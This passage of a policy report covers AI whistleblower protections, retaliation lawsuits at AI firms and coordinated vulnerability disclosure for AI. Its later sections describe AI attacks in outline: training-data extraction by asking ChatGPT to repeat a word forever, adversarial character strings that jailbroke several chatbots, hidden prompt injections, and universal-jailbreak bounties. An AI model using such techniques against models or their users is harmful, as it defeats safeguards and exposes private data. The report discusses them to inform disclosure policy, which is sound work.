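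The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that Murray did not have to show that his supervisor bore him ill will. The justices reasoned that the law forbids treating an employee worse because of a report, whatever the manager felt about it. A manager who dismisses a whistleblower in the sincere belief that they would be happier in another job can still be retaliating.

This matters at AI companies, where a manager may like a safety researcher and share some of their worries, yet decide that the team would ship faster without that researcher. Murray's case continued after his victory. In 2025, 13 years after he lost his job, the appeals court threw out his verdict again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision. The court held that the report must actually have affected the decision.

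Since January 2024, California has also had a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone soon after protected activity, according to the employment lawyer Smith (2026). The draft bill on LegiPlex sets the period at 90 days, so the presumption would apply to the engineer, who was dismissed after six weeks, and the company would have to produce evidence of another reason. The presumption appears in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Whether it also covers reports of catastrophic risks that involve no lawbreaking is less clear, because SB 53 put that protection in a separate chapter.

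### Where to bring the claim, and by when

The federal AI whistleblower bill, S. 1792, would use much the same procedure as Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. In California, an employee can sue in state court immediately or complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

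| | S. 1792, if enacted | SB 53 and the California Labor Code | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days without a decision | State court or the Labor Commissioner | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days without a decision |
| Deadline | Apparently 90 days at the Labor Department; years in court | Generally three years in court; one year at the Labor Commissioner | 180 days at the Labor Department |
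| What the worker must prove | The report was a contributing factor | The report was a contributing factor | The report was a contributing factor |
| What the employer must then prove | Same action anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Same action anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Same action anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Lost pay | Doubled, with interest | Paid once | Paid once, with interest |
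| Other remedies | Reinstatement, compensatory damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages through a related claim | Reinstatement, special damages, legal fees |
| Jury | Yes, in federal court | Yes, for damages in state court | Yes, in federal court |
| Forced arbitration | Forbidden | Not forbidden by SB 53 | Forbidden |

The deadline in S. 1792 needs attention before Congress passes it. The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But a worker must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and for those complaints the bill uses the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days to file. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but extends the deadline to 180 days, which S. 1792 does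 not do. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore be unable to sue, even with most of the six years left.

S. 1792 has a similar gap on burdens of proof. It applies the aviation law's burdens to complaints at the Labor Department but does not mention them for lawsuits, while Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies them to both. A court would probably apply the same burdens to lawsuits, since it would be odd for the test to change when a case moved to court. But a company with a lot at stake would have reason to argue otherwise, and adding one sentence to the bill would prevent that argument. Congress may have less time to revise the text than the bill's slow progress suggests, because Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's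 best chance of reaching a vote.

Speed also matters to the public because a frontier developer can finish and release a model long before a retaliation case reaches trial. LawAI notes that SB 53 lets covered employees ask for an injunction, and that the Labor Code gives the same remedy to employees who report breaches of the act. A judge could order the company to take the engineer back while the case continues, which might give someone who knows about the exposed weights the access needed to close the accounts. The company would probably object that it no longer trusted the engineer with that access.

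### What the engineer could recover

Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months without work. The lost pay, usually called back pay, would be $600,000. Sarbanes-Oxley would give the engineer that amount with interest. S. 1792 would double it to $1.2 million, also with interest.

Earnings from another job normally reduce the award. If the engineer had spent the last 12 of those months in a job that paid $300,000 a year, the back pay would fall to $300,000. S. 1792 doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that a court should subtract the new earnings before doubling, giving $600,000.

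A dismissed whistleblower may lose more in shares than in salary. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest in stages over several years, and a dismissed worker loses the shares that have not yet vested. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, concerned shares that people had already earned.

Suppose the engineer had a stock grant worth $1.6 million that vested evenly over four years. In 18 months, $600,000 of it would have vested. If a court treated those shares as back pay, S. 1792 would double them too, and the engineer would receive $2.4 million for salary and shares together. If the court treated them as ordinary compensatory damages, the total would be $1.8 million. If the shares had tripled in value since the grant and the court used the later price, the total would be $4.8 million with the shares as back pay and $3 million with them as compensatory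 damages.

The bill does not define back pay, so it doesn't settle which approach is right. American courts have often let wrongly dismissed employees recover lost stock benefits, but they expect evidence that the shares would have vested and of what they were worth. The value is harder to prove for a private company, whose shares have no daily market price. Congress could state that back pay includes equity that would have vested, and set a date for valuing it. Reinstatement could solve part of the problem by restarting the vesting, although most people would find it unpleasant to return.

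California's fixed penalty is much too small to affect a frontier developer. An employer that retaliates is liable for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee rather than to the state, according to FindLaw's text of section 1102.5. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.002% of its revenue. The maximum was already $10,000 in the 2005 code, and consumer prices have risen by well over half since then.

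LawAI rightly concludes that this fine will not deter such a company, and that deterrence would have to come from lawsuits. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court left in place about $8 million in damages for a company's top lawyer, who was dismissed after reporting suspected bribery in China. The total included $5 million in punitive damages, which a jury can award for malicious or oppressive conduct. He had sued for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, a claim that California's courts developed separately from the whistleblower statutes. The court cancelled a further award that had doubled his back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act, because he had not gone to the SEC.

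Legal fees determine whether many people can sue. The jury in Murray's case awarded him nearly $1 million, and the trial court ordered UBS to pay more than $1.7 million for his lawyers. Without that order, his legal fees would have exceeded his award. Smith writes that many sound claims in California became worth pursuing only in 2021, when successful employees gained the right to recover fees. Under S. 1792, the relief for a successful worker "shall include" reasonable fees, while SB 53 only authorises the court to award them.

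### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

An engineer's suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates these rules. Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and then his supervisor, dismissed him on 15 September 2025. Kim sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His account comes from the complaint his lawyers filed, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), and no court is known to have tested its allegations.

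Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI spent too little on safety. He warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and he told Ba that it was biased. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved full-time to the safety team and studied whether the model treated racial groups differently. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, with a copy to Ba.

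On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the work and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out", and dismissed him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined by telephone and objected. According to the complaint, Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had kept changing his reason.

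If these facts are true, Kim can show knowledge and harm easily. He complained to the man who dismissed him, and he lost his job. He also has several kinds of evidence for the causal link:

- the dismissal came three days after he briefed Musk and just before a planned presentation;
- he says that Ba had called AI safety "useless";
- the stated reason concerned the safety project itself, and Ba allegedly did not keep to one explanation.

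Whether Kim made a protected disclosure is a harder question. He was dismissed two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so his main claim rests on section 1102.5, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law. His complaint cites the federal crime of distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, which requires knowing that the recipient intends to use the information for violence. xAI could answer that a chatbot that might help an unknown bomber does not meet that requirement. The complaint also cites a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, but its wording reads more like a policy statement than a rule that a company can break.

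Kim's consumer-protection theory seems stronger. He says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe, unbiased and accurate. A company that knows its product is biased and advertises it as unbiased may be breaking a law that isn't specific to AI. Kim only needs to have had reasonable grounds for his belief, but he will have to show that his reports disclosed facts pointing to a violation and did not merely ask for a safer model.

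The complaint also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. This is one of its clearest accusations of lawbreaking, but it does not allege that Kim reported the conduct. Section 1102.5 would not cover a breach of EU law anyway.

Kim brought a second retaliation claim under section 98.6, which contains the 90-day presumption. He also sued for wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of an implied promise of good faith. In the last claim, he alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He asks for compensation and punitive damages but names no figure. If he wins, the parties could also dispute what the shares are worth. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and was about to go public when Kim sued.

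xAI's side of the story is mostly missing. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. No public answer from either company, and no ruling in the case, is known as of early December 2026. xAI could try to prove that the project really was failing, or that Ba wanted to spend the money elsewhere. It could also question Hendrycks's impartiality, since he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. These arguments might persuade a jury that had doubts about the causal link. If Kim proved the link, xAI would need clear and convincing evidence that Ba would have dismissed him without his complaints, which would be difficult if Ba did keep changing his explanation.

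If Kim signed an arbitration agreement, xAI might also ask the court to send the dispute to a private hearing. A federal appeals court recently let eight former SpaceX employees keep their case in open court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. They relied on special rules for sexual harassment disputes, which would not help someone fired for warning about biological weapons.

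### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January 2026 raises a different problem, because the company gave a reason unrelated to safety work. Beiermeister had opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual content. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal, using anonymous sources, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* summarised the story. OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

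Outsiders have no good way to tell which of these accounts is true. The dismissal followed a leave of absence, as Futurism's Landymore noted, and came about three months after Sam Altman announced the adult mode. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with OpenAI investigating a colleague's complaint and acting on what it found. OpenAI may have had good reasons for publishing little about the investigation, including the colleague's privacy, but publishing little would also protect the company if the accusation were an excuse.

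Sayidali and colleagues write of Beiermeister that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". That is true on the public evidence, but even if OpenAI admitted that it dismissed her because she opposed the launch of an erotic chatbot, it might not have broken the whistleblower laws. Selling sexual content to adults is generally legal, so opposing the launch as unwise would not be a report of lawbreaking. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk had taken effect only days before her dismissal, and it would not cover the dangers of an erotic chatbot.

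Her more specific concerns might qualify. According to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), she reportedly worried about content that exploited children and about whether the company could keep minors away from adult material. Federal law prohibits child sexual abuse material, so an employee who told a manager that the product would produce it might have reasonable cause to believe she was disclosing a violation. A court would need to know what she said, to whom, and whether the product already broke the law or might do so after launch.

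If Beiermeister met that requirement, the contributing-factor test would help her considerably. She would not have to prove that the discrimination complaint was false, only that her warnings played some part in the dismissal, perhaps because executives treated the complaint more severely than they would have treated one against an ally. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as a careful investigation and similar treatment of other executives. She is not known to have filed a lawsuit, so neither side has had to produce this evidence.

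### Why mixed motives are hard to prove

Retaliation is hard to prove because managers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for making a report, and they may not admit it to themselves. The evidence that could reveal their reasons, such as messages, drafts and personnel files, belongs to the company, so the worker usually has to decide whether to sue before seeing it.

Safety staff have a further problem, because disagreeing with colleagues is often part of their job. A researcher who objects to three launches in a year may be right each time and still get a reputation for being difficult. If the company then dismisses the researcher for working badly with others, the behaviour it cites and the reporting may have taken place in the same meetings. A court has to separate what the researcher reported from how they reported it, even though the manager may never have made that distinction.

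Employers also have a fair concern that someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could make a report to gain protection. The 90-day presumption would then make an ordinary dismissal look suspicious. The employer can answer with records from before the report, which is one reason courts look closely at dates. In Wadler's case, Bio-Rad produced a critical performance review dated before his dismissal, but computer records showed the chief executive had created it afterwards.

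Judges and juries also look at how the company treated people who did similar things but reported nothing. This comparison works well in a bank with hundreds of traders, but badly in a safety team of six or for a vice president with no real equivalent. The employer's burden of proof especially helps workers in such cases, because the side that must produce clear and convincing evidence will usually lose when there is little evidence.

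### Paying people to report

Most of what a worker recovers for retaliation is meant to compensate for harm. A worker who receives back pay has usually spent months or years worrying and ends up roughly where they started. Some American laws also pay people for useful information, whether or not anyone has retaliated against them.

Dodd-Frank's reward scheme is the best-known example. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive an award if the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. If the SEC collected $20 million from a frontier developer that had lied to investors about its security, the whistleblower would receive $2 million to $6 million, or 5 to 15 years of the engineer's salary. The SEC pays from a special fund, so the award does not reduce what harmed investors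 get back. The agency sets the percentage based partly on how important the information was and how much the person helped. It can pay less to someone who delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing.

The scheme also accommodates employees who warn their employer first, by treating a report made to the SEC within 120 days as if it had been made on the date of the internal report. People can submit tips anonymously through a lawyer. The scheme restricts when staff whose main job is compliance or internal audit can receive awards. A similar rule in an AI scheme would need careful drafting, because it could exclude the safety and security staff who know most.

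Workers can already earn a reward under the False Claims Act for reporting weak security, if the company has promised the government that it will be secure. A private person can sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15% to 30%. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. The former official who brought the case received $250,000. An AI engineer could use the law if the employer sold models to the government under a contract that required it to protect those models.

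The SEC's percentages would be harder to apply to AI safety, because many of the dangers AI whistleblowers describe lead to no fine. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so an award of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000 for one violation. For the engineer, that is three to nine months' salary for a report that could end their career at the leading companies. A covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. The same would be true of someone who reported a security lapse under S. 1792, which protects such reports without penalising the lapse.

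A scheme for AI could instead pay a sum that does not depend on a fine. The U.S. State Department's Rewards for Justice programme does this, for example, for information that helps prevent terrorist attacks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose whistleblower programmes as one of six ways for governments to check that others are obeying rules on large-scale AI development. These programmes would "enable and incentivize" staff to make narrow, non-public reports. The researchers consider them simpler and closer to ready than monitoring devices attached to AI chips, but warn that their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

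Officials would still have to decide how much to pay for a warning. If the engineer's report leads the company to close the contractors' accounts, nobody will know whether a thief would have used them. Large payments for predicted disasters would encourage exaggeration, and payments that grew with the damage would encourage people to wait before reporting. A fixed award of perhaps one or two years' pay would limit both problems. The state would pay it only after independent specialists had confirmed that the danger was real and that the company had failed to deal with it. At the engineer's salary, each confirmed report would cost $400,000 to $800,000, which the state could raise through a levy on large frontier developers without waiting for one of them to break the law.

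## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its extension to AI

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product relies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, since laws against retaliation do not help them. Security specialists developed this practice over several decades, mostly without legislation.

### The procedure and its standards

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps finders and makers deal with each other. In its guide to disclosure, CERT/CC divides the procedure into six phases:

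1. Discovery: a researcher finds a vulnerability.
2. Reporting: the researcher tells the maker privately, or tells a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. Validation: the maker acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the maker develops and tests a repair, usually a software update called a patch.
5. Public awareness: the maker or the finder publishes the flaw and its remedy.
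6. Deployment: users install the patch.

Publication usually comes with credit to the finder and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC prefers that makers assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, but it will assign them if the makers decline or lack the authority. Credit is often the finder's only reward, and a record of published finds helps researchers get work.

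Two international standards describe how makers should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing the results. ISO/IEC 30111, last revised in October 2019, covers checking and repairing the vulnerability between those two steps (ISO/IEC, 2019). CERT/CC adapted its disclosure phases from ISO/IEC 30111. Companies can ignore both standards, since ISO addresses the disclosure standard to makers that choose to practise disclosure.

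### Why finders set deadlines

A company that receives a private report of a vulnerability has little commercial reason to fix it quickly, because the repair costs money now and customers who do not know about the flaw cannot complain. The finder cannot order a repair, but a deadline for public disclosure can make delay embarrassing, because customers will learn of the flaw on a known date whether or not the company has fixed it.

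CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after they are first reported, even if no patch exists. It considers this deadline already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects keeping unpatched vulnerabilities secret indefinitely. In its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish at once to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore also gives researchers a reason to wait.

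Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. Until November 2026, if a maker released a patch by the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users could install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team had dropped this waiting period and would publish 90 days after every report, with shorter deadlines to follow. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a maker releases a patch on day 47, and users have 43 days to install it before publication on day 90. If the maker released the patch on day 90, users would have no time to install it first.

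AI developers also need such rules, because they now find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets fixed time limits for disclosure, while OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets none.

| Finder | Limit in December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
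| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None | None | May publish without the maker's consent |

A deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in 12 years, including ones for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic is more flexible and may give an extra 14 days to a vendor that is making progress.

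Vendors that Project Zero consulted objected that a very short deadline would lead companies to fix the flaws the team reported before more serious ones found by others. They also feared that some companies would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in the change over 14 months, which gives slow companies time to improve, but a deadline could still lead them to fix a minor flaw before a serious one.

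### The leaking service, step by step

Suppose the researcher in the case of the leaking service notices on Saturday 12 September 2026 that their chat history contains a stranger's conversations. (A fault in ChatGPT had a similar effect in March 2023, when some users could see the titles of other people's chats.) With a cooperative company, the procedure might run as follows:

- Monday 14 September: the researcher sends a private report explaining how to reproduce the leak, and gives 13 December, 90 days later, as the date of publication.
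- Thursday 17 September: the company acknowledges the report. OpenAI, for example, aims to do this within three business days.
- Monday 21 September: the company's engineers reproduce the leak and find the cause.
- Wednesday 23 September: they correct the fault on the company's servers.
- Sunday 13 December: the researcher publishes, unless both sides have agreed on an earlier date.

The service runs on the company's own computers, so the fix protects every user at once. The company and the researcher could reasonably publish that same week. Companies often assign no CVE identifier to such a flaw because customers have nothing to update, and the researcher's credit may be just a line on a web page.

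If the company did not reply, the researcher could ask CERT/CC to step in. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to contact the company themselves. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to make contact. If they took the case and wrote to the company on 29 September, after 15 days of silence, they would aim to publish on 13 November, a month before the researcher's own date.

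The researcher might instead discover that someone was already selling the conversations online. Under Project Zero's rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the researcher would then publish on 21 September, seven days after the report, because secrecy would mostly protect the attackers.

European privacy law sets a separate, much shorter deadline. A company must tell the data protection authority about a leak of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the engineers first confirmed the leak on 21 September, the company should have told the authority by 24 September.

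### The finder's legal position

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and contains no exception for research. A researcher who saw a stranger's conversations in their own history has probably committed no offence, since they did not seek access to them. Confirming the leak is riskier, because if the researcher changed a number in a web address to call up another person's conversation, a prosecutor could argue that this was intentional access without authorisation.

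Prosecutors made much the same argument against Andrew Auernheimer. In 2010, an AT&T website returned a customer's email address to anyone who supplied the ID number of that customer's iPad. Auernheimer and a partner collected about 114,000 addresses by guessing ID numbers, and Auernheimer gave the addresses to a journalist. A court sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Auernheimer collected far more data than a responsible researcher would have, since one or two addresses would have proved the flaw.

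Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make people safer. Asking the company for money in return for silence does not qualify. The policy gives researchers considerable reassurance, but it does not bind state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. A company can also still sue under the act if its losses reach $5,000 in a year. The policy may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist advice, because that is not obviously a security flaw.

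Contracts can create further risks. CERT/CC advises finders to check whether a non-disclosure agreement applies to them before reporting anything, which matters particularly to people who have worked for the product's maker.

### Safe harbours and bug bounties

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests its systems in good faith and within stated rules. It also helps protect the researcher from prosecution for unauthorised access, because the company has authorised the testing in advance. Companies often attach the promise to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports. OpenAI started one in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000 and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025.

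The value of the promise depends on its conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions and requires everyone else to comply with all applicable laws. The second condition is somewhat circular, because researchers most want a safe harbour when they are unsure whether the law permits their testing.

Secrecy terms can also take away the finder's leverage. Anthropic has moved its disclosure programme into its bug bounty. In a published version of the bounty's terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. Under such terms, the researcher with the leaking service could not announce that they would publish on 13 December. They would have to wait for the company's consent or risk losing the reward and perhaps the safe harbour.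 When Anthropic itself finds a flaw, by contrast, its policy generally lets it publish without the maker's consent once the deadline has passed.

A legislature can also create a safe harbour. Since 2016, France has protected finders who act in good faith and report only to the national cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. This protection does not depend on a company's goodwill, but a finder who also tells the maker may not qualify.

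### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of hardware and software to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027. Its reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must report it through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

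- within 24 hours, it must send an early warning;
- within 72 hours, it must describe the flaw, the attack and any countermeasures;
- within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, it must send a final report.

Severe security incidents follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

A researcher's private report does not trigger the duty, which arises only when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw. The act covers products rather than services in general, so it would apply to a chatbot's phone app and the servers the app needs, but usually not to a chatbot used only through a web browser. The privacy rules are therefore likely to matter more for the leaking service.

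In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, more than 50 security specialists warned that such reports would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The final text lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. Fewer offices then hold the details, but the list is still as valuable to a thief.

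### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

An ordinary vulnerability usually comes from a particular mistake in a program, which an engineer can find, fix and test. AI products contain plenty of these, including the server fault in the leaking service. But many of the faults people worry about in AI models don't come from a single mistake.

Some AI flaws are statistical. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every hundred tries, someone who asks once will miss the flaw 99% of the time and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. The company has the same difficulty when it checks a repair. If its engineers ask the question 300 times and see nothing wrong, the model might still fail nearly 1% of the time, which at a million such requests a day would mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers. A useful report therefore has to state how many times the finder tried and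 how often the model failed, and the company has to decide what failure rate counts as repaired.

Other flaws remain after they appear to be fixed. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually began to produce text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days after telling OpenAI. ChatGPT then began refusing requests to repeat a word forever. That blocked one attack, but the memorised text was still in the model, and another prompt might have extracted it. If the leaking service's flaw had been of this kind, the company could not have removed it in nine days.

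Disclosure is also harder when several companies' models share a flaw. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that strings of apparently meaningless characters developed on freely available models could also make ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude answer forbidden requests. They warned the companies before publishing. A finder with fewer contacts might warn only one developer before publishing, which would expose the others.

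Shared software causes similar problems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. The researchers did not break into Anthropic's own systems. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or Alt Security may have held back the flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

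Some flaws have no known complete fix. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never go away entirely, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they read. A disclosure deadline can still push a company to limit which files and accounts the model can reach. But if the finder publishes the exact wording of an attack, the attack may keep working for years. The finder would do better to publish the type of attack, how often it succeeds and what the company has done about it, and to share the wording only with those who need it.

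A model can also be dangerous without having a flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposes a reporting system for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both attackers and defenders. If a developer discovers that its new model can break into hospital computers, there may be nothing to patch, but the hospitals and the government need time to prepare. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* makes the related argument that developers should tell one another about significant risks and the remedies they have found.

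### A disclosure system for AI flaws

Testing whether a model will give dangerous answers generally requires asking for them, which a developer's terms of use may forbid. An honest tester can therefore lose their account or worry that the company will sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers voluntarily commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if it followed established disclosure practices, and the technical one would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts.

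Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that no company should have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. They were right, because otherwise the company in the case of the leaking service would decide whether to protect someone who had just embarrassed it.

In 2025 a follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, extended the proposal from protecting researchers to handling their reports. Its term "flaw" covers more than the security term "vulnerability", including behaviour that breaks a developer's safety policy. The paper proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept all such flaws, and a shared centre that would send each report to every affected developer. The shared centre would have helped most with the character strings that worked on several companies' models.

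Developers have adopted parts of coordinated disclosure. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous subjects. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, but testers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both schemes cover only flaws chosen by the company, rather than every kind of flaw reported by anyone.

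Europe has gone further on retaliation. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. They also agree not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would make a serious risk materially worse. This combines both of the 2024 safe harbours with a deadline, but it protects only evaluators whom a developer has accepted, not everyone with an account.

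Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement meets Anthropic's call for developers to warn each other, but outside researchers still have to work out which companies to tell.

### AI developers as finders

On 9 June 2025, OpenAI announced its policy for reporting flaws in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it said it expected the practice to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. A security engineer must review every flaw that an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it. The company normally publishes only with the maker's consent, but it can publish without consent if the maker does not respond or has not acted diligently enough. This policy is considerate towards volunteer developers, but it puts less pressure on a large company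 that wants to delay than Project Zero's policy does.

Anthropic runs a far larger effort, Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Partners originally had to keep their findings within the programme. Since May they have been allowed to share them with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards, as Quartz (2026) reported.

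Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that it has reported to open-source projects or plans to report. Before it can safely publish a flaw, it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the flaw's details that would be different if any of them changed. When Anthropic later reveals the flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the details have not changed since it was published.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026 and reported that Anthropic had marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had not been marked as fixed. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and said it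 knew of patches for 629.

The figure of 629 is probably more accurate, because it includes unannounced patches from maintainers. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic's work, twice the number of flaws marked as fixed. But even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure", which is too harsh. By its own figures, more than half of the valid entries had joined the ledger since 8 September, so many maintainers probably still had time left under the 90-day limit. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products do not appear in the ledger.

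The figures also show that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of the process. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, but only 1,862 of them had gone through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly.

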